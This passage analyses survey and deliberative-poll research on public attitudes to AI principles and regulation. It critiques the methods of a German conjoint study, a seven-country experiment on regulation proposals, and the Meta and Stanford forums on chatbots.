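Across the sample, systems with accountability averaged 3.55 and systems without it 2.75, which gives a part-worth of 0.80. To compare principles, the researchers turned the average part-worths into shares of a total:

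importance weight = principle's average part-worth / sum of all seven average part-worths

The sum was 4.31, so accountability had a weight of 0.80/4.31, or 19%.

| Principle | Average part-worth | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.80 | 19% |
| Fairness | 0.66 | 15% |
| Security | 0.66 | 15% |
| Privacy | 0.66 | 15% |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 15% |
| Explanation of decisions | 0.57 | 13% |
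| No human supervision | 0.32 | 7% |

If all seven principles had mattered equally, each weight would have been 14%. Making the principles compete seemed to change the result little, and Kieslich and colleagues conclude that Germans by and large found them equally important. But the five groups they formed by using a clustering algorithm to sort people with similar part-worths differed greatly. The next table includes each group's part-worth for fairness, calculated from the group's average ratings.

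| Group | Share | Part-worth of fairness | Rating of the system with seven ticks | Ratings of the other seven systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted everything | 31% | 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Nearly indifferent | 24% | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 to 3.5 |
| Mainly security, privacy and accountability | 15% | 0.3 | 6.1 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Mainly fairness, accuracy and accountability | 15% | 1.7 | 6.1 | 2.1 to 4.5 |
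| Mainly human supervision | 14% | −0.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 to 4.6 |

Most people in all five groups would probably have agreed that AI should not discriminate. Yet satisfying that principle raised the rating by 1.7 points in one group and had no effect on it in another.

The last three groups' ratings are useful to developers because they show which imperfect systems each group would accept. People who cared most about security, privacy and accountability gave 4.7 to a system that satisfied only those three principles. The fairness group gave that system only 2.4, but gave 4.5 to one that was fair, accurate and accountable. Together the three groups made up about 44% of the sample. The data supported either five groups or eleven, and the researchers chose five because they were easier to interpret.

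### The system with seven ticks

The 31% who wanted everything are harder to interpret because the researchers' cards showed one system with seven ticks and the others with exactly three each. Nobody saw a system with four, five or six.

The system with seven ticks was one of the four "with the principle" in every calculation, so rating it highly raised a person's part-worths for all seven principles. If someone rated it 6 and everything else 2, their part-worth for each principle would be (6 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 − 2, or 1. The group that wanted everything came close to this pattern. Kieslich and colleagues describe these people as considering all the principles highly and equally important, which may be right. But a person who never read the principles and just gave a high rating to the card without red crosses would have produced the same numbers.

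Either way, these people do not seem to have added up each system's merits. If each principle had contributed separately, the group's seven part-worths would total 7.48 points, and a system with no ticks would score 6.34 − 7.48 = −1.14 on a scale that starts at 1. They disliked every incomplete system about equally, whichever principles it failed. That could be a sincere demand, since someone may reasonably think that a tax authority should not use a system that discriminates or one that hackers can break into. Kieslich and colleagues point out that such people will be hard to satisfy because developers must eventually make trade-offs.

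The part-worth for "no human supervision" gives more reason for doubt. In this group it was 1.05, as high as for fairness. Kieslich and colleagues interpret its positive average across the whole sample as a desire for detection free of human bias. But that average was positive only because the system with seven ticks scored 5.3. If it had scored 4 and the others had stayed the same, the part-worth would have been about zero. A green tick marks whatever is next to it as good, much as the word "unbiased" does, and some respondents may have liked the tick more than the removal of human supervision. However, the group that wanted human supervision rated the system with seven ticks lowest, so its members must have read at least the line about supervision.

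Kieslich and colleagues expected people to rate every principle highly if asked about each one separately, so they used a conjoint design to make people choose between imperfect systems. Their design did not fully force this choice, because it included a system that met every principle and let people give the same rating to any number of systems.

### Indifferent, inattentive or overtaxed

Before the analysis, the researchers removed 104 people who had given all eight systems the same rating. This makes sense when estimating importance weights, because those people's answers contain no differences to explain. But it makes the public look more sensitive to principles than it was. With the 104 added back to the 267 people in the nearly indifferent group,

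share with little or no sensitivity = (267 + 104) / (1,099 + 104) = 31%

The share who wanted everything falls to 29%, and the three groups with more selective preferences fall from 44% to 40%.

Kieslich and colleagues take the nearly indifferent group's answers at face value, and worry that companies will implement ethical principles carelessly if a quarter of the public doesn't demand them. But this group rated the risk of AI at 5.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.2 in the fairness group, and trusted AI less. Some may have doubted that a tick on a card guarantees anything. Among the 104, anyone who gave every system a 1 may have objected to automated tax investigations altogether, a firm attitude that none of the seven principles would change.

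Inattention is another possibility, and the study did little to exclude it. The researchers removed people for carelessness only if they had rushed through the questionnaire, skipped many questions and spent less than 20 seconds on the 179-word introduction. Only one person met all three conditions. Someone who skipped the introduction but answered everything else would have stayed in the sample.

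However, careless respondents would not all end up in the indifferent group. Someone who picked ratings from 1 to 7 at random would typically get part-worths about 1.4 points above or below zero, farther from zero than any of the sample averages, and the algorithm could have put them in any of the groups. Model fit could not have identified them either, because the model used eight numbers, a baseline and seven part-worths, to describe each person's eight ratings. It therefore fitted everyone's answers perfectly, including random ones.

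The task may also have been too hard. It involved 56 ticks and crosses in all, and people in the indifferent group had less education and less interest in AI than those in the fairness group. The group that wanted human supervision was about as old as the indifferent group and had about as little education, yet its preference was clear. This fits with the task being difficult, because checking one line on each card is easier than weighing seven.

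The data can't show how many of the 31% were indifferent, weren't paying attention or found the task too hard. Showing people one of the systems twice would have helped. Someone who gave it a 3 both times and also gave 3s to the others would probably have been indifferent, while someone who gave it a 2 and then a 6 would probably have been guessing. A short question about what a tick next to "no human supervision" meant would have identified people who misunderstood it.

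The results also concern a single hypothetical use of AI in one country. A taxpayer who fears a false accusation has an obvious reason to put accountability first, but people might weight the principles quite differently for a chatbot.

### Agreeing to regulation and choosing a regulator

A much larger experiment corrected some of these weaknesses by making people choose. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They first asked people to rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, a little above "somewhat agree".

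Each person then saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

Aiming for safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Putting governments instead of firms in charge raised it by 2.9 points, as did making rules international instead of national. These figures understate the preferences, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, about 61% of choices went to the proposal aimed at safety (0.5 + 0.0625/0.57). When proposals differed on either of the other two features, choices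 split only about 53 to 47.

Because the same people both rated and chose, the experiment also shows that ratings obscure differences in support that are clearer in choices. On the seven-point scale, the estimated averages for all eight possible kinds of regulation fell between 4.5 and 4.8, with innovation-oriented national rules written by firms lowest and safety-oriented international rules written by governments highest. When people had to choose, these two kinds were selected 41% and 59% of the time. Relative to its margin of error, the effect of safety was nearly twice as large in the choices as in the ratings.

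Demand for international rules looks much weaker when people have to choose between them and national ones. In the Melbourne survey, at least 60% of people in every country, including China and the United States, endorsed international law on AI. When Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to choose, Chinese people preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The two results are compatible because people can welcome both kinds of rule, but only Lundgren and Tallberg's result would help a government decide which to put first.

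The next table compares each country's general support for regulation with the effects of the three features on people's choices, in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant.

| Country | "AI requires regulation" (1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
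| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |

People in China and Britain gave almost the same answer to the general question, but their choices between proposals had little in common. British people mostly chose by whether a proposal aimed at safety, which hardly mattered to Chinese people. Chinese people most wanted the government to be in charge. As with the general statements about democracy in 1960, agreement that AI requires regulation poorly predicted what people would support in a specific case.

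The way people in China use rating scales may also partly explain the country's high agreement. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to response style. Inattention is a less likely reason for the weak effect of safety in China, because 69% of Chinese respondents passed a demanding attention check, compared with 61% overall.

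Making people choose between proposals doesn't eliminate careless answers either. People picked the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, so appearing first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 11.6 percentage points, almost as much as aiming for safety did. Random assignment kept this from distorting the averages, since each kind of proposal appeared first equally often, but many individual choices still depended partly on position on the screen. Excluding people who had failed the attention check made the preferences only slightly stronger.

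We also can't tell from the 61% for safety how many people hold that preference firmly. The figure would be the same if 61% always chose safety and 39% always chose innovation, or if 22% always chose safety and 78% chose at random. Each person saw about five pairs in which the aims differed, so researchers could count how often each person took the same side.

Some evidence suggests that the choices were not entirely random. People who had called AI a risk to society chose safety more often than those who had called it an opportunity, and people who favoured international cooperation in general chose international rules more often. However, both groups had stated these views a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to be consistent. The preference for safety was also about as strong among the 23% who answered three factual questions on AI correctly as among everyone else, so it wasn't confined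 to people who knew little about AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments' approaches are out of step with public opinion, and that America's reliance on innovation, firms and national rules is furthest from what people prefer. The direction of that finding is well supported, but respondents still chose proposals with the least popular kind of regulation about 41% of the time. The proposals' features were also fairly abstract and attractively worded. One proposal would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms", and respondents did not have to consider the drawbacks of pursuing that safety, such as a delay to a useful medical tool.

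The same method could test support for "AI should be unbiased" by having people choose between two chatbots, each with a visible fault. One might answer every political question but lean slightly towards one party, while the other shows no lean but refuses a third of the questions. Someone who wants an unbiased chatbot only if they give up nothing for it would pick the first.

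## Opinions before and after discussion: the Meta and Stanford forum on chatbots

Making people choose between proposals does not help much if they have never thought about the subject. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey people, give them information and time to discuss the issue, and then ask the same questions again. The political scientist James Fishkin first proposed the method in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1988, according to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation.

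Fishkin (2006), in *Strategies of Public Consultation*, gives two reasons for distrusting ordinary polls. People with one vote among millions have little reason to study an issue, and polls record opinions that may not exist. For the second point, he cites Converse's work and the invented Public Affairs Act. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, suggest that "minimal attitudes" may often be a better term than nonattitudes, because many people have some view but have barely thought about it.

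A deliberative poll usually takes a weekend. The organisers interview a random sample and send those who agree to take part a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board checks the briefing for balance beforehand. Participants discuss the proposals in randomly assigned small groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence. A control group answers the questionnaire both times but does not attend.

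### A weekend on how chatbots should behave

On 28 and 29 October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the principles chatbots should follow. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, about a third of whom were interested in taking part. Of those interested, 1,545 joined the discussions and 1,108 others served as controls. The groups met by video, and software instead of a human moderator managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members.

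Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). To estimate the effect of the event, Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

For example, one proposal would let chatbots draw on earlier chats to offer "the best user experience" without having to tell the user. American participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The average among the controls, who had no discussion, fell from 5.14 to 4.77, so the effect of taking part was about −0.6. The controls' drop was more than a third as large as the participants'. Events in the news may have changed the controls' minds, or the first survey may have made them think about privacy.

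The table shows some proposals that barely moved and some that moved a lot. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Proposal | Country | In favour before | In favour after | Effect on average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use people's online activity to personalise chats, with their permission | Brazil | 84% | 83% | +0.22 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | Brazil | 78% | 78% | +0.05 |
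| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | Germany | 78% | 78% | −0.43* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | Spain | 75% | 88% | +0.99* |
| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | Germany | 42% | 51% | +1.01* |
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | United States | 44% | 34% | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | Brazil | 42% | 30% | −1.15* |
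| Stop chatbots with an entertaining personality from answering questions outside it | United States | 43% | 58% | +0.28 |

The last row shows why the control group matters. Support rose by almost 16 points, one of the largest increases in the forum, but the control group's average rating also rose, and the effect remaining after that comparison was not significant. Much of the increase came from people who had stopped answering "don't know". The share giving that answer fell from 24% to 13%.

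Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons across 36 proposals and four countries and found 30 significant effects, 11 of them in Spain and only four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven in total. The discussions therefore changed some opinions, but in most comparisons the participants' average rating did not move detectably more than the control group's.

The highest starting support for any proposal was 84% (first row), less than for the statement that a chatbot should be unbiased. This is probably because the organisers included conditions and drawbacks in the proposals, which gave people something to oppose. The forum therefore provides little direct evidence about principles that 91% of people endorse, with one exception.

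### Agreeing that users should know, but not how often

The organisers asked how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. Participants could choose only one answer, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the results.

| How often the chatbot should say it is a bot | US before | US after | Spain before | Spain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every response | 34% | 19% | 22% | 6% |
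| Periodically | 27% | 37% | 29% | 43% |
| When the user first registers | 30% | 39% | 39% | 45% |
| Never, because users should assume it | 6% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Don't know | 3% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Before the discussions, 91% of Americans chose one of the first three answers, all of which support the principle of telling users at some point. Afterwards 95% did. But at least 17% of American participants changed their answer about how often to tell them, and the most popular answer went from the most frequent reminder to the least frequent. A developer who trained a chatbot in early October to announce itself with every response would have followed the most popular American answer, but by the end of the month only 19% preferred it.

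The shift was larger than the control group's in both countries, though the comparison is rough. American participants started out more in favour of frequent reminders than the controls, so some of the change may be regression to the mean. The averages also appear to include "don't know" answers, scored as a fifth step beyond "never".

Discussion also seems to have made people pay more attention to the conditions in a proposal. Two proposals would let chatbots use past conversations for "the best user experience", one only if the user is informed and the other even if the user is not. The next table shows how much more support the first had than the second. The last column gives the change in the gap between the two proposals' average ratings, after subtracting the control group's change.

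| Country | Gap in support before | Gap in support after | Widening beyond the control group, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 36.4 points | 47.4 points | 1.2 |
| Germany | 43.3 points | 49.7 points | 0.1 |
| Spain | 28.2 points | 46.5 points | 1.4 |
| United States | 23.5 points | 40.5 points | 0.6 |

Some people may at first have responded to the pleasant phrase "the best user experience" and noticed the condition only after talking about it. Chang and colleagues did not test these gaps for significance. In Brazil, before the discussions, support for drawing on national organisations was 53% whether or not the proposal made an exception for those that violate human rights. Afterwards, support was 18 points higher with the exception than without it. The proposals about local organisations fit the explanation less well, because the exception made slightly less difference after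 the discussions than before.

### What a change of answer means

When support falls from 44% to 34%, the people who changed their answers may have had no view to begin with, or they may have had one and learned something. A 2003 deliberative poll on American foreign policy looks like a case of learning. Participants arrived wanting to cut foreign aid, and only 18% knew that it took up 1% or less of the federal budget. According to Fishkin, 64% knew this afterwards, and a majority wanted to increase aid. Someone who opposes foreign aid because they wrongly think it is very expensive still has a real attitude.

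Fishkin and Luskin report that the participants who end up knowing the most usually account for most of the overall change in opinion. One poll, held before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro, produced no appreciable change in voting intentions, and they suggest this was because Danes were already well informed after six earlier referendums on European matters. Both findings support the idea that people change their answers when they learn something new. Neither finding shows whether people had a view at the start, because people without one can also learn new facts.

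The control group could help to settle this. Its 1,108 members answered the same questions twice without discussion, much as Converse's panel did. If many of them switched sides at random, many of the participants' first answers probably didn't reflect real opinions either. If nearly all repeated their answers while participants changed theirs, the participants had probably held views and revised them. It would also help to know whether participants' first answers predicted their final ones, and whether those who had learned a relevant fact changed their answers most. Chang and colleagues report group averages and percentages, which can't answer these questions.

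Participants learned a modest amount. The share of Americans who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 34% to 50%, but the share who knew what data chatbots learn from rose only from 20% to 24%. On questions with a single right answer, "don't know" answers tended to fall as correct answers rose, so Chang and colleagues think participants were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge rather than correcting false beliefs.

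### What it means when nothing changes

The organisers argue that unchanged opinions deserve attention too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is fair for proposals that came with a list of drawbacks. Someone who still wants chatbots to ask permission after spending an hour on the drawbacks is more likely to hold a real opinion than someone who clicked "agree" on a web page.

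But individuals can change their minds even when the total barely moves. In Brazil, support for using people's online activity with their permission went from 83.9% to 83.2%. Anywhere from under 1% to about 33% of participants could have changed sides, the maximum being 16.8% who stopped supporting it and 16.1% who started. In Germany, support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship stayed at 78%, while opposition rose from 5% to 9% and the average rating fell. Some people who had been undecided evidently came to oppose the limit.

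Participants may also have kept an opinion because nobody in their group seriously challenged it. This is most likely when everyone in the group already accepts the principle. The organisers could check by comparing the final answers of groups whose transcripts contain a strong objection with those of the other groups. Randomly choosing which groups hear an objection would be better, because groups that raise one themselves probably contain more doubters.

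To test support for "AI should be unbiased", the organisers could have an expert argue to half the groups that a chatbot which treats both parties' claims alike will mislead people whenever one party has its facts wrong. If support fell only in those groups, the earlier agreement had depended on nobody mentioning the problem. If support held, the organisers would still need to ask what the chatbot should do when one party is wrong, because people could all keep the principle and give opposite answers, as they did about how often a chatbot should identify itself.

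### Later forums on AI agents and smart glasses

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and 1,033 controls. The participants preferred agents that let users actively choose what the agent remembers and that ask clarifying questions before producing anything, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the university centre that houses the Lab.

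In November 2025, six companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal took part in a forum on AI agents with 503 people in India and the United States. Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants became more open to agents acting independently when offered safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. These findings are more useful to a developer than agreement that agents should be safe, because they identify a specific safeguard and the tasks for which people want it.

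Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives more detailed results for Meta's forum on AI glasses, also held in November 2025. Among 319 Americans, support for controlling when the glasses process their surroundings, and recording only on command, rose from 72.5% to 85.5%, while "don't know" answers fell from 10% to 2%. Among people who gave an opinion, support rose about half as much, from 81% to 87%. The report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so we can't tell how much of this smaller rise came from the discussions.

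The glasses forum also suggests that discussion does not stop people from endorsing principles that are in tension. Before the discussion, 47% agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses at work or school, and 63% agreed that the workplace or school should decide. Afterwards, 49% and 80% agreed. At least 9% must therefore have endorsed both principles before the discussion, and at least 30% after it. Some may have meant that an employer should set limits and leave the rest to the individual, which is sensible, but the ratings don't show where they would set those limits.

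### Pressure from the group

Critics worry that people in a discussion adopt whatever view the group approves of, which would add social desirability bias to the final answers rather than remove it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that groups tend to move further in the direction they already lean, partly because members hear more arguments for that side and partly because they want to fit in. Others expect confident, educated members to dominate the discussion.

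Fishkin and Luskin reply that participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach a verdict, that moderators make sure both sides get a hearing, and that the final questionnaire is confidential. In their data, about half the groups became more extreme, and opinions within a group sometimes converged and sometimes spread out. Large majorities of participants also said that no small set of people had dominated, though when Fishkin and Luskin wrote, their only evidence on this point was these impressions and their own.

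These results count against Sunstein's prediction, but they don't rule out social pressure that pushes every group in the same direction. "Transparency" and "consent" sound as good in a discussion as on a questionnaire, and someone who has praised them aloud may want to stay consistent even when answering in private. Organisers could test this by having some people read the briefing and watch the experts without joining a group. If those people changed their answers as much as the people in groups did, group pressure would be an unlikely cause.

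The software that runs the discussions could also influence people. In the glasses forum, 20% of American participants agreed that the software had sometimes tried to sway their group's opinions. Since this was an agree-disagree statement, some of them may have agreed out of habit.

### Who writes the briefing

The briefing materials determine which arguments all participants hear, so Stanford has outsiders check them. For the forum on agents, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists several academics and civil society groups as reviewers, including the Collective Intelligence Project, which had helped run the 2023 vote on Claude's rules. Expert panels with opposing views also give some protection against one-sided materials.

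Reviewers can more easily balance the arguments on a page than notice a missing option. Companies that build chatbots sponsor these forums and have an interest in which options people consider. The share of participants who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after the event by 1 to 12 points in all ten national samples that the Lab compares from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 forums. Learning what AI can do might well have this effect, but so might spending a weekend at an AI company's event. The Lab gives no control group figures for this question.

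Sponsors and researchers can also emphasise different parts of the same results. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* first mentions public support for personalised AI, whereas Stanford's summary begins with transparency, consent and privacy. Randomly splitting a sample in two and giving each half a briefing by a different author would show how much the framing of the briefings matters. Fishkin and Luskin themselves listed the effect of the briefing materials as an open question in 2005.

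### Participants who no longer resemble the public

Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed in 2023 took part in the discussions. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and call the results generalisable to the public. But this weighting can't correct for differences in interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

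The controls had also expressed interest, so they are a fairer comparison group than the general public would be. Still, 74% of them completed the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, so the two groups may have differed in commitment. In Germany, the two groups' ratings differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussions. *The Civic Summit*, a paper on another deliberative poll, notes that researchers have long disputed how representative the people who attend are.

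Fishkin and Luskin found in earlier polls that people who attended were only a little older, better educated and more interested than those who stayed away. They accept that participants no longer resemble the public after learning about the issue, because the method is meant to have that effect. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged.

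This is a good argument for using the results to advise a legislature, which makes rules on behalf of people who have no time to study them. It is less convincing as a reason to use them in designing a chatbot, whose users will react to its behaviour without having attended a forum. Before the discussions, a third of the American sample wanted the chatbot identified with every response, while the informed answer afterwards was to identify it once or periodically. A developer who follows the informed answer will overrule many users' first reaction, perhaps rightly, and should not describe the result as simply what the public wants.

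### Whether the changes last

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab hopes that informed opinion can provide "durable steers" for a technology that changes quickly. The published results of the AI forums don't show whether informed opinion lasts, because they cover only one survey before the event and one after it. According to Zaller and Feldman's theory, people's answers after a weekend of discussion will mostly reflect the arguments they have just heard. As people forget these arguments, they may return to their old answers.

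A third survey of both groups several months later would test this. If participants' answers changed much less between the second and third surveys than the controls' did, the discussions would have left participants with something more like an attitude than they had before, even on proposals where total support had not changed.
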